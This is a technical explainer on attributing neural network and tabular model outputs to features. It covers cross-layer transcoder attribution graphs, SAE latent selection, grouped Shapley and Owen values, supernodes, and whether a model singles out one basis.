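They first replace the model's MLP blocks with a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its latents reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. On its own, the resulting model is only a rough copy of the original. With the largest transcoder for their 18-layer model, the copy and the original had the same most likely next token on half of the test prompts.

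They then adapt the copy to one prompt. At every layer and word position, they add the transcoder's error on that prompt as a constant. They also freeze the normalisation denominators and the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original model on this prompt.

With these parts frozen, the input to each latent is a linear function of the activations of earlier latents. The edge from a source s to a target t is

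A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the linear paths from the source's decoder directions to the target's encoder direction. This is the earlier formula of coefficient times sensitivity, with the target's input in place of the model's output. For example, if two latents have activations of 2 and 1 and weights of 1.5 and −1, their edges are 3 and −1. If an error contributes another 2, the target's input is 4.

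The errors appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that an error affected the output but not what caused the error. The graph also shows what information attention moved between words but not why the model attended to those words.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the nodes and edges that have the least direct or indirect influence on the output. With their default settings, pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

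An error's influence on a target depends on how the rest of the target's input is split among latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates influence by dividing the absolute value of each incoming edge by the sum of the absolute values for that target, then multiplying these fractions along each path and adding up the results. In the example, the latents contribute 3 and −1 and the error's edge has an absolute value of 2, so the error has a third of the influence on the target. If a single latent supplied the same net contribution of 2, the error would have half the influence, although neither the error nor the target's input would have changed.

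Zhuo and colleagues use this calculation for the *replacement score*, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that avoids error nodes. They trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base that differed in how they select active latents. Selecting ten latents in every layer gave an average score of 0.577 over 100 prompts. Selecting the same total number from all 36 layers together raised it to 0.617. A third transcoder had the largest reconstruction error of the four but still scored 0.589, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active latents.

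Ameisen and colleagues note that the same procedure works with neurons instead of transcoder latents. Anthropic had used a cross-layer transcoder to study how one model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues tried a similar approach with neurons on the same question in a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and selected 23 by hand. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

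The researchers knew which groups to look for, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be. Their interventions provide better evidence, because changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. They could also change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions by adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron.

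### When an intervention changes the active latents

An attribution graph includes only the latents that are active on the original prompt. An intervention can activate others. This happens often with a *TopK SAE*, which scores each latent, keeps the k highest scores as activations and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose k is 1 and two latents have scores of 1.00 and 0.95. An intervention in an earlier layer lowers the first score to 0.90 and leaves the second unchanged. The activations then change from (1.00, 0) to (0, 0.95), but a graph that keeps the original selection predicts (0.90, 0).

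In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured this effect with SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. Each SAE keeps 16 of 32,768 latents. In 84% of cases, ablating one latent changed which latents the next layer's SAE kept. The graph's median error was 0.739 relative to the size of the true change in activations. The error fell to 0.121 when Li applied the predicted changes to the scores of all the latents, including the inactive ones, and selected the top 16 again.

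The problem is much smaller for SAEs that use ReLU, whose latents rise gradually from zero instead of jumping. In a similar model, selecting again reduced the graph's error from 0.075 to 0.022.

However, more accurate predictions of the latents led to less accurate predictions of the model's output. Li inserted both sets of predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in its preference between verb forms with the true change. Over 4,893 interventions, the average error was 0.146 logits with the original selection and 0.285 after selecting again, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change.

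This happened because the latents change abruptly even when the model's activation changes only slightly. On the TopK SAEs that Li tested, the latents that switched on or off typically produced a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the total change in the activation. The reconstruction error also changes and cancels the excess, but Li's test held the error fixed. Much of the switching therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule rather than from the model's computation.

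Keeping only active latents also makes graphs from different SAEs look less alike. Li trained SAEs on the same two layers from different random starts and tried to rebuild one SAE's graph from another's. To do this, Li wrote each latent's encoder and decoder directions in one SAE as combinations of a few directions from the other. Measured by squared weights, this recovered 85% of the first graph when the second kept all its latents, but only 47% when it kept just the active ones. Adding back the 10% of inactive latents that were closest to being selected recovered 73% of that drop. So two graphs can appear to disagree because each leaves out latents that narrowly missed the cutoff.

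### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

A transcoder can match a model's outputs without computing them in the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the usual training penalty encourages cross-layer transcoders to replace several of the model's steps with a single one.

Suppose a model computes B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this with one latent for each step. Since a latent's decoder reaches later layers, a single latent can also detect A and write both B and C directly. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use grows with a latent's activation times the combined length of its decoder directions. Two directions of length 1, one for each layer, have a combined length of √2, or about 1.41. If we ignore the function that caps the penalty and give each latent an activation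 of 1, the penalty is 1.41 for one latent that writes to both layers and 2 for two separate latents. For nine layers, the penalties are 3 and 9.

The paper demonstrates the problem on a small hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the parts of the two XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents responded to combinations of inputs and produced the final output directly. Transcoders trained separately on each layer can't skip the second layer this way, and they recovered both steps.

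The evidence from language models is less clear. In Gemma-2-2B, a cross-layer transcoder assigned nearly all the direct contributions to the output to latents in the first two layers, while per-layer transcoders spread them fairly evenly across layers. The transcoders came from different groups, so differences in training may explain part of this result. When training was matched on GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder still had many more active latents in the first layer than in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. Zhuo and colleagues also found that early layers received more latents than expected from how hard those layers are to reconstruct.

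The paper then compares two graphs for a passage of the MIT software licence, where Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" as the next word in a list of verbs. In the cross-layer graph, the model appears to have memorised the passage. The per-layer graph also contains latents that are active on any list of present-tense verbs and raise the probability of another such verb. Steering against these latents changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The result on the invented licence shows that the latents' directions affect the output in text the model can't have memorised, but the cross-layer graph could still be right about the original passage, because nobody knows how the model computes the answer.

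Per-layer transcoders aren't guaranteed to be faithful either. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that a transcoder can use a different mechanism from the original network's, even when that network has one layer and computes the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

### When two circuits contradict each other

In the first two rows of the earlier table, one analyst keeps (1, 0), another keeps (1, 1), and both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.75. As with the earlier ablations of (1, 0), the results are compatible because the analysts ran different experiments, which left activations of (3, 0) and (2, 2). For the same reason, a circuit of 200 neurons doesn't contradict a circuit of 100 latents, even if both are almost perfectly faithful. Each result shows that one set of units is enough when the experimenter ablates the rest in a particular way.

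Circuits found in different bases conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention on the model. In the XOR network, the cross-layer graph implies that the second layer could still produce the answer without the first layer's results, while the per-layer graph implies that it could not. Cutting the connection between the layers stops the network from producing the answer, so the cross-layer graph is wrong about this, even though both transcoders reproduce the output on all 16 inputs.

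Two circuits in the same basis are easier to compare. If the model is linear and both tests use the same ablation values, two circuits with no units in common can both have a faithfulness of 0.9 only if the credits of the remaining units sum to −0.8 times the total. In a nonlinear model, both could be faithful because either one is enough to produce the output, as with max(x₁, x₂). Each would then have a completeness close to 1, which would rule out any claim that the model depends on that circuit alone.

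## How should several features be credited as one concept?

In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues sorted 23 neurons into six groups and named each group after a concept, such as "Texas". Lenders similarly tell an applicant that "payment history" lowered a credit score, although the model uses several separate numbers about late payments. To credit such a group, an analyst needs a rule for turning several features into one score.

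### Three rules

The simplest rule is to score each feature separately and add up the scores. Another is to treat each group as one player, whose members are always present or absent together, and compute Shapley values for the groups. Game theorists call this the *quotient game*. The *Owen value* also credits the group as one player, but then divides the group's credit among its members.

The Owen value averages over fewer orders than the Shapley value because the members of a group must join consecutively. If a and b form a group and c is on its own, the possible orders are abc, bac, cab and cba. In the median model, where any two of the three features are enough for an output of 1, c changes the output only if it joins second. c is never second in these orders, so it gets no credit.

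| Rule | Credit to a | Credit to b | Credit to the group | Credit to c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the members' scores | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Treat the group as one player | none given | none given | 1 | 0 |
| Owen value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The last two rules always give the group the same total credit. *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) shows that the members' Owen values add up to the group's value in the quotient game. Other methods have the same property but divide the credit differently inside the group. The *two-step Shapley value* gives each member the credit it would get if the group's features were the only ones, plus an equal share of the group's remaining credit. Suppose a model computes the product ac, and the analyst groups a with an unused feature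 b. The group gets 1/2 under both methods. The Owen value gives all of it to a, but the two-step value gives 1/4 each to a and b, because neither has any effect without c and the whole 1/2 is therefore shared equally.

Treating groups as players also saves computation. With 50 features in five groups of ten, computing the exact Shapley values of all the features takes more than 10¹⁵ evaluations of v, while the quotient game takes 32. The Owen value takes about 16,000 for each group. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, see no reason to prefer adding the features' Shapley values, since it takes longer and the totals aren't generally the Shapley values of a game between the groups. But adding has the advantage, noted earlier, that a group's total doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the other features.

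The merging formula implies that the choice of rule can matter only if some interaction involves at least two features in the group and at least one outside it. With integrated gradients (IG), adding the features' scores always gives the same result as treating the group as one feature.

### Different records of the same facts

Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, argue for treating groups as players, using examples from credit scoring. In one example, a model computes

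σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here x₁ counts payments less than three months late, x₂ counts payments more than three months late, and x₃ is another feature. The applicant's values are 0, 40 and 20, and the baseline is zero. Either x₂ or x₃ alone brings the output close to 1, so each gets about 1/2, and the payment features get 1/2 between them.

The lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late, both of which are 40. Any one of the three features is now enough, so each gets about 1/3 and the two payment features together get 2/3. If the payment features count as one player, they get 1/2 under both descriptions. This quotient game uses the model's output only with the whole payment history present or absent, so no invertible recoding inside the group can affect it.

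IG gives the payment features the same total under both descriptions because this recoding is linear. The totals no longer match when the recoding uses ratios, which are common in finance. In a bankruptcy example, Chen and colleagues replace a company's retained earnings with the ratio of earnings to total assets. With the ratio's baseline set to zero, the summed credit of earnings and assets falls from 0.58 to 0.49 under IG and from 0.66 to 0.50 under Shapley.

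Adding the credits of separate features can also attribute less risk to a worse record. For the model σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), suppose x₁ and x₂ describe late payments and a higher output means a higher risk of default. If x₁ rises from 2 to 4 while the others stay at 2, the summed Shapley credit of the payment features falls from 1.33 to 1.17, and their summed IG credit falls from 2 to 1.5. Their credit as one player stays at 1. This credit can never fall when the payment record worsens, because each term in its formula is the output with the group minus the output without it, and a worse record can only raise the output with the group.

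Chen and colleagues found the same problem in a model trained on a public credit dataset. They took an applicant with several late payments and moved one payment from the "30–59 days late" column to the "60–89 days late" column. The summed Shapley and IG credits for late payments both fell, but the summed Owen values did not.

### Categorical variables

Unlike "payment history" in credit scoring, a categorical variable offers an independent answer to how much attribution its columns should get together, because the variable existed before the analyst split it. *One-hot encoding* gives each category its own yes-or-no column. *Dummy encoding* omits one category's column and represents that category with zeros in all the others.

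Amoukou and colleagues prove that treating the columns that encode a variable as one player recovers the original conditional Shapley values of both that variable and the other features. The common practice of adding the columns' scores generally recovers neither.

A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose a model outputs X for applicants from the north and 0 for everyone else. Applicants are split equally between the north, south and east, and X has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on region. For a northern applicant with X = 1, the conditional Shapley values are as follows.

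| How the model receives region | Credit to X | Sum of the columns' credits | Columns as one player |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One-hot encoding | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Dummy encoding, north left out | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Dummy encoding, east left out | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

In the first row, X adds 1/3 if it joins before region, because the applicant has a one-in-three chance of being northern. It adds 1 if it joins after region, so its average credit is 2/3. Splitting region into separate columns creates intermediate cases. For example, a column showing that the applicant isn't from the east raises the chance of the north to 1/2, so X adds 1/2 if it joins after only that column. The choice of columns affects how often these cases occur, which changes the credit for X even though X hasn't changed.

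In a simulation with three continuous features and one three-category variable, Amoukou and colleagues found that adding up the credits of the categorical variable's encoded columns could give the wrong sign. For one observation, the sum had different signs under one-hot and dummy encoding. In a test on 1,000 new observations, adding produced large errors for almost all of them, and dummy encoding did much worse than one-hot encoding.

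Treating the columns as one player also avoids some impossible inputs under the interventional rule. If the analyst keeps the "north" column but fills in the other region columns from a random applicant, the input may describe someone who lives in two regions at once.

An analyst may still want to know which columns a model relies on, and the Owen value shows this by dividing the variable's credit among its columns without changing the total. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, describe categorical features as a natural use for such values. The calculation is faster for models built from decision trees, because under the interventional rule features that a tree doesn't use get no credit from it. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of features in each tree rather than in the whole dataset. In CatBoost,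 a program whose trees use the same split at every branch of a given level, a tree can't use more features than it has levels, and it rarely has more than 15 levels. Filom and colleagues derive an exact Shapley formula for such trees and extend it to the Owen value.

### Binning age and merging races

Some changes to a feature discard information, and grouping columns can't restore it. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested two common changes of this kind, sorting ages into ranges and combining racial categories. They used two sets of 2018 US census data from Virginia. One records whether each of 46,144 people earns more than $50,000, and the other records whether each of 25,524 people has public health insurance.

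In one set of tests, a new model was trained for each way of recording age. For some people in the data, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of features. Among people for whom age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Some of this change reflects differences between the models. The income data has only eight features, so age could move 20 places only because the ranking counts each column of a categorical variable separately. The rank of age therefore depends on how finely the analyst has split the other features.

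Other tests kept the model fixed and changed only the data given to SHAP. For one person in the income data, sorting ages into 12 equal ranges and replacing each age with the median of its range moved age from first to fifth in importance. Hwang and colleagues also used an optimisation program to search for ranges that would make age look as unimportant as possible, which usually hid age better than equal ranges did. For race, they summed the credits of the one-hot columns. Combining the White and Black categories brought the credit for race close to zero in the insurance data.

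These results are consistent with the finding that Shapley values are unchanged by an invertible recoding of a single feature, because grouping ages into ranges isn't invertible. A 30-year-old and a 34-year-old may end up in the same range, and their original ages can't be recovered. The explanation then describes the model's response to slightly different people. Hwang and colleagues checked how often the scores still added up to the model's original decision. With the optimised age ranges on the income data, the scores implied a different decision for about 11% of people with two ranges and about 5% with seven. The race result is more worrying for an auditor, because the scores for the merged White and Black category still matched the model's decision in 98% of cases. An auditor who receives only the processed data can't detect the merger from the scores, so Hwang and colleagues recommend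 that audits also cover data preparation.

### Grouping features that depend on one another

When no original variable defines the group, an analyst can group strongly related features. This can remove the disagreement between interventional and conditional credit. An example is the earlier model AB, where A and B are independent, have means of zero and equal 1 at the input, with C, an exact copy of B, added as a third feature.

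| Rule for B and C | Interventional credit | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|
| Add their scores | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Treat them as one player | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value, total | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen value, B and C separately | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two value functions give every group the same credit if the groups are independent, however strongly the features within a group depend on one another. This is because whole groups are either present or absent, and the present ones carry no information about the absent ones. The last row shows that the two value functions disagree again when the analyst divides a group's credit among its features.

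Grouping also makes interventional credit more stable when a lender retrains a model. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if two models differ only slightly on average on real data, their conditional credits can differ only by a limited amount. Interventional credits generally have no such limit, but the interventional credit of each group does when the groups are independent.

The two models from Zhao and colleagues, 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂, agree on realistic data but divide the interventional credit between the features very differently. The pair's combined credit is 21 in both models, so a lender who reports only that total would give applicants the same explanation before and after switching models.

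Real groups are rarely fully independent, so it matters how much dependence between them affects the result. In simulations with ten features, Jullum and colleagues compared adding the attributions of the features in each group with treating each group as a single player. The two results differed more as the features became more correlated. When they fixed the correlation inside each group at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups, the results differed only slightly if the correlation between groups was weak.

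A nonlinear model with interactions between groups also showed a large gap, even when all the features were independent. Each of those interactions involved only two features, one from each group, and by the merging formula, such interactions can't create a gap. The result may therefore come from errors in estimating the averages.

Miroshnikov and colleagues find the groups using the *maximal information coefficient*, a measure of dependence that can also detect nonlinear relationships. A clustering program repeatedly joins the most closely related features into a tree of possible groupings. The analyst then chooses which level of the tree to use.

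The main drawback of grouping is that it loses detail. A group containing credits of 5 and −5 can have a score of zero. In a car insurance example, Jullum and colleagues sort a model's features into personal information, track record and car information. For a single mother of four, personal information raises the predicted chance of a claim the most. They say this is unsurprising, since she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. But the group's score can't show whether the model relied on either fact, because the group also includes her income, education, marital status and sex. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would need the separate scores, and would then have to choose between the interventional and conditional rules again.

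### Letting the model choose the groups

The groups can also come from the model's own interactions. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, test whether two sets of features, P and Q, interact by calculating

|v(P ∪ Q) − v(P) − v(Q)|

with v measured from the output when all features are absent. If the result exceeds a small threshold, the method looks for the interacting features and puts them in one group. Once no two groups interact, each group's credit is the output it produces alone, which is also its Shapley value when the groups are the players.

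For the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, each feature has an ordinary Shapley value of 1. Sivill and Flach find this misleading, because setting x₂ or x₃ to zero lowers the output by 2, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it by 1. Their method gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the group of x₂ and x₃.

The method works best for models that are sums of small, separate parts. Because all three features interact in the median model, they form one group with a credit of 1, and the analyst learns only the total. A large neural network could easily produce the same result. Raising the threshold would split the group, but the scores would then leave out some interactions.

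### Supernodes in attribution graphs

An attribution graph can contain hundreds of latents, so researchers often combine several into a labeled *supernode*. The combined graph needs new edges. Edges into a latent add up, so a supernode's contribution to a single latent is the sum of its members' edges to that latent.

Edges that lead into a supernode are harder to combine. Suppose an analyst groups target latents P and Q, and another latent adds 1 to P's input and 4 to Q's. The edges sum to 5, but this sum depends on the scale of each target, which is arbitrary. If Q is a ReLU latent, doubling its encoder weights and bias and halving its decoder direction doesn't change what it writes to the model, but it raises the second edge to 8 and the sum to 9.

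Weighting each edge by the target's effect on the output solves this problem. If each unit of input to P raises the output by 3 and each unit of input to Q raises it by 0.5, the combined edge is 1 × 3 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. After the rescaling, Q's effect per unit is 0.25, so the combined edge is still 5. These weights measure influence on one chosen output, so a different output needs different weights.

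Combining latents from several layers into one supernode can also create a loop. If a supernode contains latents from layers 3 and 9, it can both influence and receive input from a latent in layer 6. The original graph has no loops, because information only moves forward through the layers. To trace influence through the network, an analyst should therefore calculate it on the original graph and combine the results afterwards.

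Researchers usually form supernodes by hand. Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, automate this by comparing the contexts in which latents are most active. They describe each context by the model's activations at all layers, and weight it by how active the latent is there. The distance between two latents is the least movement of weight needed to turn one set of contexts into the other, counting both how much weight moves and how far. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby latents. Rescaling a latent doesn't affect the result, because the method uses only relative activations.

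To test the groups, Cao and colleagues had a language model write a caption for half of the latents in a supernode. The model then had to pick out the remaining members from a mixture that included latents from other supernodes. The table shows average scores over 200 circuits, where 1 is perfect.

| Circuit | Model | Optimal transport | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 latents in 5 groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.60 | 0.58 |
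| 50 latents in 5 groups | GPT-2 Small | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 200 latents in 20 groups | Gemma-2-2B | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 200 latents in 20 groups | GPT-2 Small | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The improvement over the best alternative is small, although no single alternative did best in all four rows. The test also measures whether the latents seem to share a meaning, not whether they share an effect. Two latents can be active in the same contexts but push the output in opposite directions. The method would place them close together, and their edges could cancel when an analyst combined them.

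### Recombining split latents

Grouping can undo some of the effects of splitting in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In the earlier punctuation example, a broad latent split into five narrow ones. If the analyst adds the five credits on each token before summarising across tokens, the group gets a credit of 10 on every punctuation mark, as the broad latent did. Its average and 99th percentile are both 10 again, and the unrelated latent with a credit of 3 ranks second again.

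The order of adding scores and taking percentiles matters. Adding the five latents' separate 99th percentiles would give 50, because the sum would combine five scores that never occur on the same token.

Absorption is harder to undo. In the earlier example, full absorption moved the general latent's credit of 2 to the specific latent, which then had 3. Grouping the two latents gives 3, which is too much for the general concept. To recover the 2, an analyst has to separate the specific latent's direction into general and specific parts and assign only the general part to the group.

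Recombining therefore works well for latents that are parts of one concept, but not for latents that mix several. It also requires the analyst to find all the parts. If the analyst finds only three of the five punctuation latents, the group's average credit is 6 rather than 10.

### Do the effects of latents add up?

In a linear model, the effects of individual features add up to their combined effect, but the layers after an SAE are nonlinear. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how much this nonlinearity matters. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents and removed random subsets, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They fitted an additive model with one fixed effect per latent, then tested its predictions on new subsets. The tests covered six behaviours, including subject-verb agreement and recalling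 facts, in three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

Summing a fixed effect for each latent often predicted the results well. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of new subsets averaged 0.978 over the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Allowing each pair of latents to interact raised the average to 0.996 and improved the correlation in all 18 cases.

The learned latents also did better than random mixtures of the same 16 contributions. Ma and colleagues made the mixtures by rotating the contributions, which kept their total and the directions they covered the same. In all 18 cases, fixed effects left more of the variation unexplained with the mixtures than with the latents. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the unexplained share was 2% with the latents and 12% with the mixtures. Random mixtures are an easy comparison, however, and the test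 doesn't show that latents would do better than neurons.

These results suggest that the choice between the three group rules may often make little difference for the 16 latents. The summed Shapley values can differ from the group's Shapley value only because of interactions among three or more latents, and a model without such interactions ranked the subsets almost perfectly. Interactions between pairs of latents do matter for ablation, for example when either of two latents is enough to produce an answer.

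Ma and colleagues tested combinations of 16 published steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B and measured their effects on 1,400 exam questions. Assigning each direction a fixed effect left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding effects for pairs of directions reduced this only to 39%. Some of the remainder may be fitting error, but researchers shouldn't assume that the effect of steering with a whole group is the sum of its members' effects.

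The effects of latents may not add up even when the SAE reconstructs activations well. Across six SAEs for the same layer of a smaller model, the reconstruction error on a prompt was almost unrelated to how well fixed effects predicted which combination of latents would have the largest effect.

### Choosing and testing a group

Categorical variables come with their own groups. In the other cases, the analyst makes at least part of the choice. Even when a program sorts the features, the analyst has to set the number of supernodes, the threshold for an interaction or the point at which clustering stops. Jullum and colleagues write that there is no gold standard for grouping features, and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings.

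An analyst who chooses the groups after seeing the scores can search for a convenient answer, as the optimisation program did with age ranges. This search is harder if the analyst chooses the groups on one set of examples and scores them on another, or publishes the groups in advance.

The most direct way to test a group inside a network is to intervene on the whole group, as Arora and colleagues did with groups of neurons. A stronger test would compare each group with random groups of the same size that contribute equally large vectors to the activation. Otherwise, a group might seem important only because the intervention made a large change to the activation. The test should also use new prompts, since a group chosen by studying one prompt may not work on others.

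Intervening on the whole group can't show that every latent belongs in it. To check, the analyst can remove one latent at a time from the group and repeat the test. A latent whose removal makes no difference on any prompt may have been included only because its label seemed to fit the concept. However, two latents that can replace each other would both appear unnecessary, so the analyst should also try removing latents in pairs.

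## Does the model itself single out one basis?

The choice of features would be less of a problem if the model itself singled out one basis. Attribution scores in that basis would describe the model, without the partial dependence on the analyst's choice that any other basis would introduce. Researchers call a basis *privileged* if the network's architecture singles it out. The neuron basis is privileged in some parts of a network but not in others. A sparse dictionary could also be singled out if it were the only one that fits the activations.

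### Neurons behind a ReLU

In the rewritten network from the earlier example, the first neuron holds h₁ − h₂ instead of h₁, and the output weights are (2, 3) instead of (2, 1). Its output matches the original network's on every input if the layer is linear, but can differ if a ReLU acts on each neuron. On an input where the original neurons hold (1, 2), the original network outputs 4. The first rewritten neuron receives 1 − 2 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the rewritten network outputs 6.

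To avoid this, a matrix A applied before the ReLU must have the same effect as some matrix B applied after it:

ReLU(Az) = B · ReLU(z) for every z

*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) proves that the only invertible matrices that meet this condition are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. A few test inputs show why. Let eⱼ be the input that is 1 at neuron j and 0 elsewhere.

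- At −eⱼ the right side is zero, so column j of A can't contain a negative number.
- At eⱼ the ReLU changes nothing, so column j of B equals column j of A.
- At eᵢ − eⱼ the right side is column i of A. If some row of A had positive numbers in both columns i and j, the left side would be too small in that row.

Each row of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive.

The two remaining changes, reordering and rescaling neurons, don't affect a neuron's gradient-times-activation score. Reordering only changes the labels, and rescaling multiplies a neuron's activation and divides its gradient by the same number. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions, also allow only reordering and rescaling.

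The theorem compares networks of the same width and requires them to agree on every possible input. A wider network can compute the same function with different neurons. For example, if two identical copies replace a neuron, each with its outgoing weights halved, each copy gets half the credit. The choice of neurons is also less constrained if the networks only have to agree on the inputs an analyst studies. If two neurons are positive on all of those inputs, the ReLU doesn't alter them, and the analyst can mix them as long as the mixtures stay positive too.

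A privileged basis, such as the neuron basis, can still be hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(p + q), where p is 1 for French text and q is 1 for computer code. If the output rises by 4 for each unit of the neuron's activation, the neuron gets a credit of 4 on both a French novel and a Python script. Circuits of such neurons can be as small as circuits of latents, but the credit doesn't show which concept was present.

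### The residual stream

The architecture of a standard transformer does not single out a basis for the residual stream. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes how each layer adds its output to the stream, and how attention layers and the final output layer read from it through linear maps. No nonlinearity acts on the stream's coordinates one at a time, so an invertible linear transformation can change the axes without changing what the model computes, provided the weights that read from and write to the stream are adjusted to compensate. Many models normalise the length of the activation before each layer reads it, which largely limits these transformations to rotations and reflections, but a rotation is enough to change how much credit each coordinate receives.

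Saurez and colleagues argue that linear reading nevertheless gives some features a fixed place. If the model reads a feature as w · h, two activations with the same reading can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. The information that matters for the feature therefore lies in the same subspace in every context. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output layer in place of the usual linear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear classifier trained on its activations reached only about 20%. A linear output layer would have required a representation that a linear classifier can read. In runs where the model arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear classifier succeeded too.

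This gives the model some measurements of its own, but not a basis. In the earlier terms, w is a measuring row, and the direction that goes with it depends on the other features in the list. The output layer also has one row per vocabulary token, usually many more rows than the stream has dimensions.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

This section is about whether the activations determine the dictionary itself. Earlier, we took the dictionary as given and discussed which code to choose when it has more directions than dimensions.

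Suppose the activations lie on three rays from the origin, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A dictionary that may use only one direction per activation must contain all three to rebuild every activation. A dictionary with just (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild them too, but it needs both directions for points on the third ray. For the model 2h₁ + h₂ at the activation (2, 2), the larger dictionary gives all 6 units of credit to (1, 1), while the smaller one gives 4 to (1, 0) and 2 to (0, 1). If the activations filled the plane evenly, no set of directions would stand out.

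Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a general version. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a list of M, with coefficients that are never negative. They call the corresponding features *atomic*. Two conditions make them unique:

- Different codes with at most K active features must produce clearly different activations.
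- Every set of K features must occur together somewhere, and in sufficiently varied proportions.

Any other dictionary that meets the first condition and rebuilds every activation exactly must then have more directions or more features active at once. It needs at least K active features, and if it has fewer than M directions, it must sometimes use at least 2K. A dictionary with the same M and K is the same dictionary, apart from the order of its features. The two-direction dictionary in the example is exactly at the 2K limit, since it has fewer directions but twice as many active at once. The theorem therefore singles out one dictionary only if the analyst cares more about having few active features than about having few directions in total.

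The second condition fails when one concept implies another. As in the absorption example, the general and specific directions can then share the same activation in many ways:

w₁ + w₂ = (1 + λ)w₁ + (w₂ − λw₁)

Here w₁ is the general direction, w₂ is the specific one and λ is any positive number. Peng and colleagues treat the versions as equivalent because each feature is active on exactly the same inputs in both. But they aren't equivalent for attribution, because with the earlier sensitivities of 2 and 1, the credits change from 2 and 1 to 4 and −1 when λ is 1.

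### What trained SAEs find

Two studies found problems with the expectations that larger SAEs are more complete and that repeated training runs agree. Both expectations should hold if trained SAEs are approaching a unique dictionary.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. They tested completeness by *stitching*, which inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, the reconstruction improves. If it repeats information, the reconstruction gets worse because the same part of the activation is counted twice, so the researchers replace the smaller SAE's similar latents with it.

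Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE for GPT-2 Small, 879 had a close counterpart among the 768 latents of a smaller SAE, and 657 did not. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Attribution with the smaller SAE would have to assign the credit for what such a latent represents to something else, often the reconstruction error.

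Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training examples are the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used an average of about four to describe each of the other SAE's 49,152 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given descriptions of the meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

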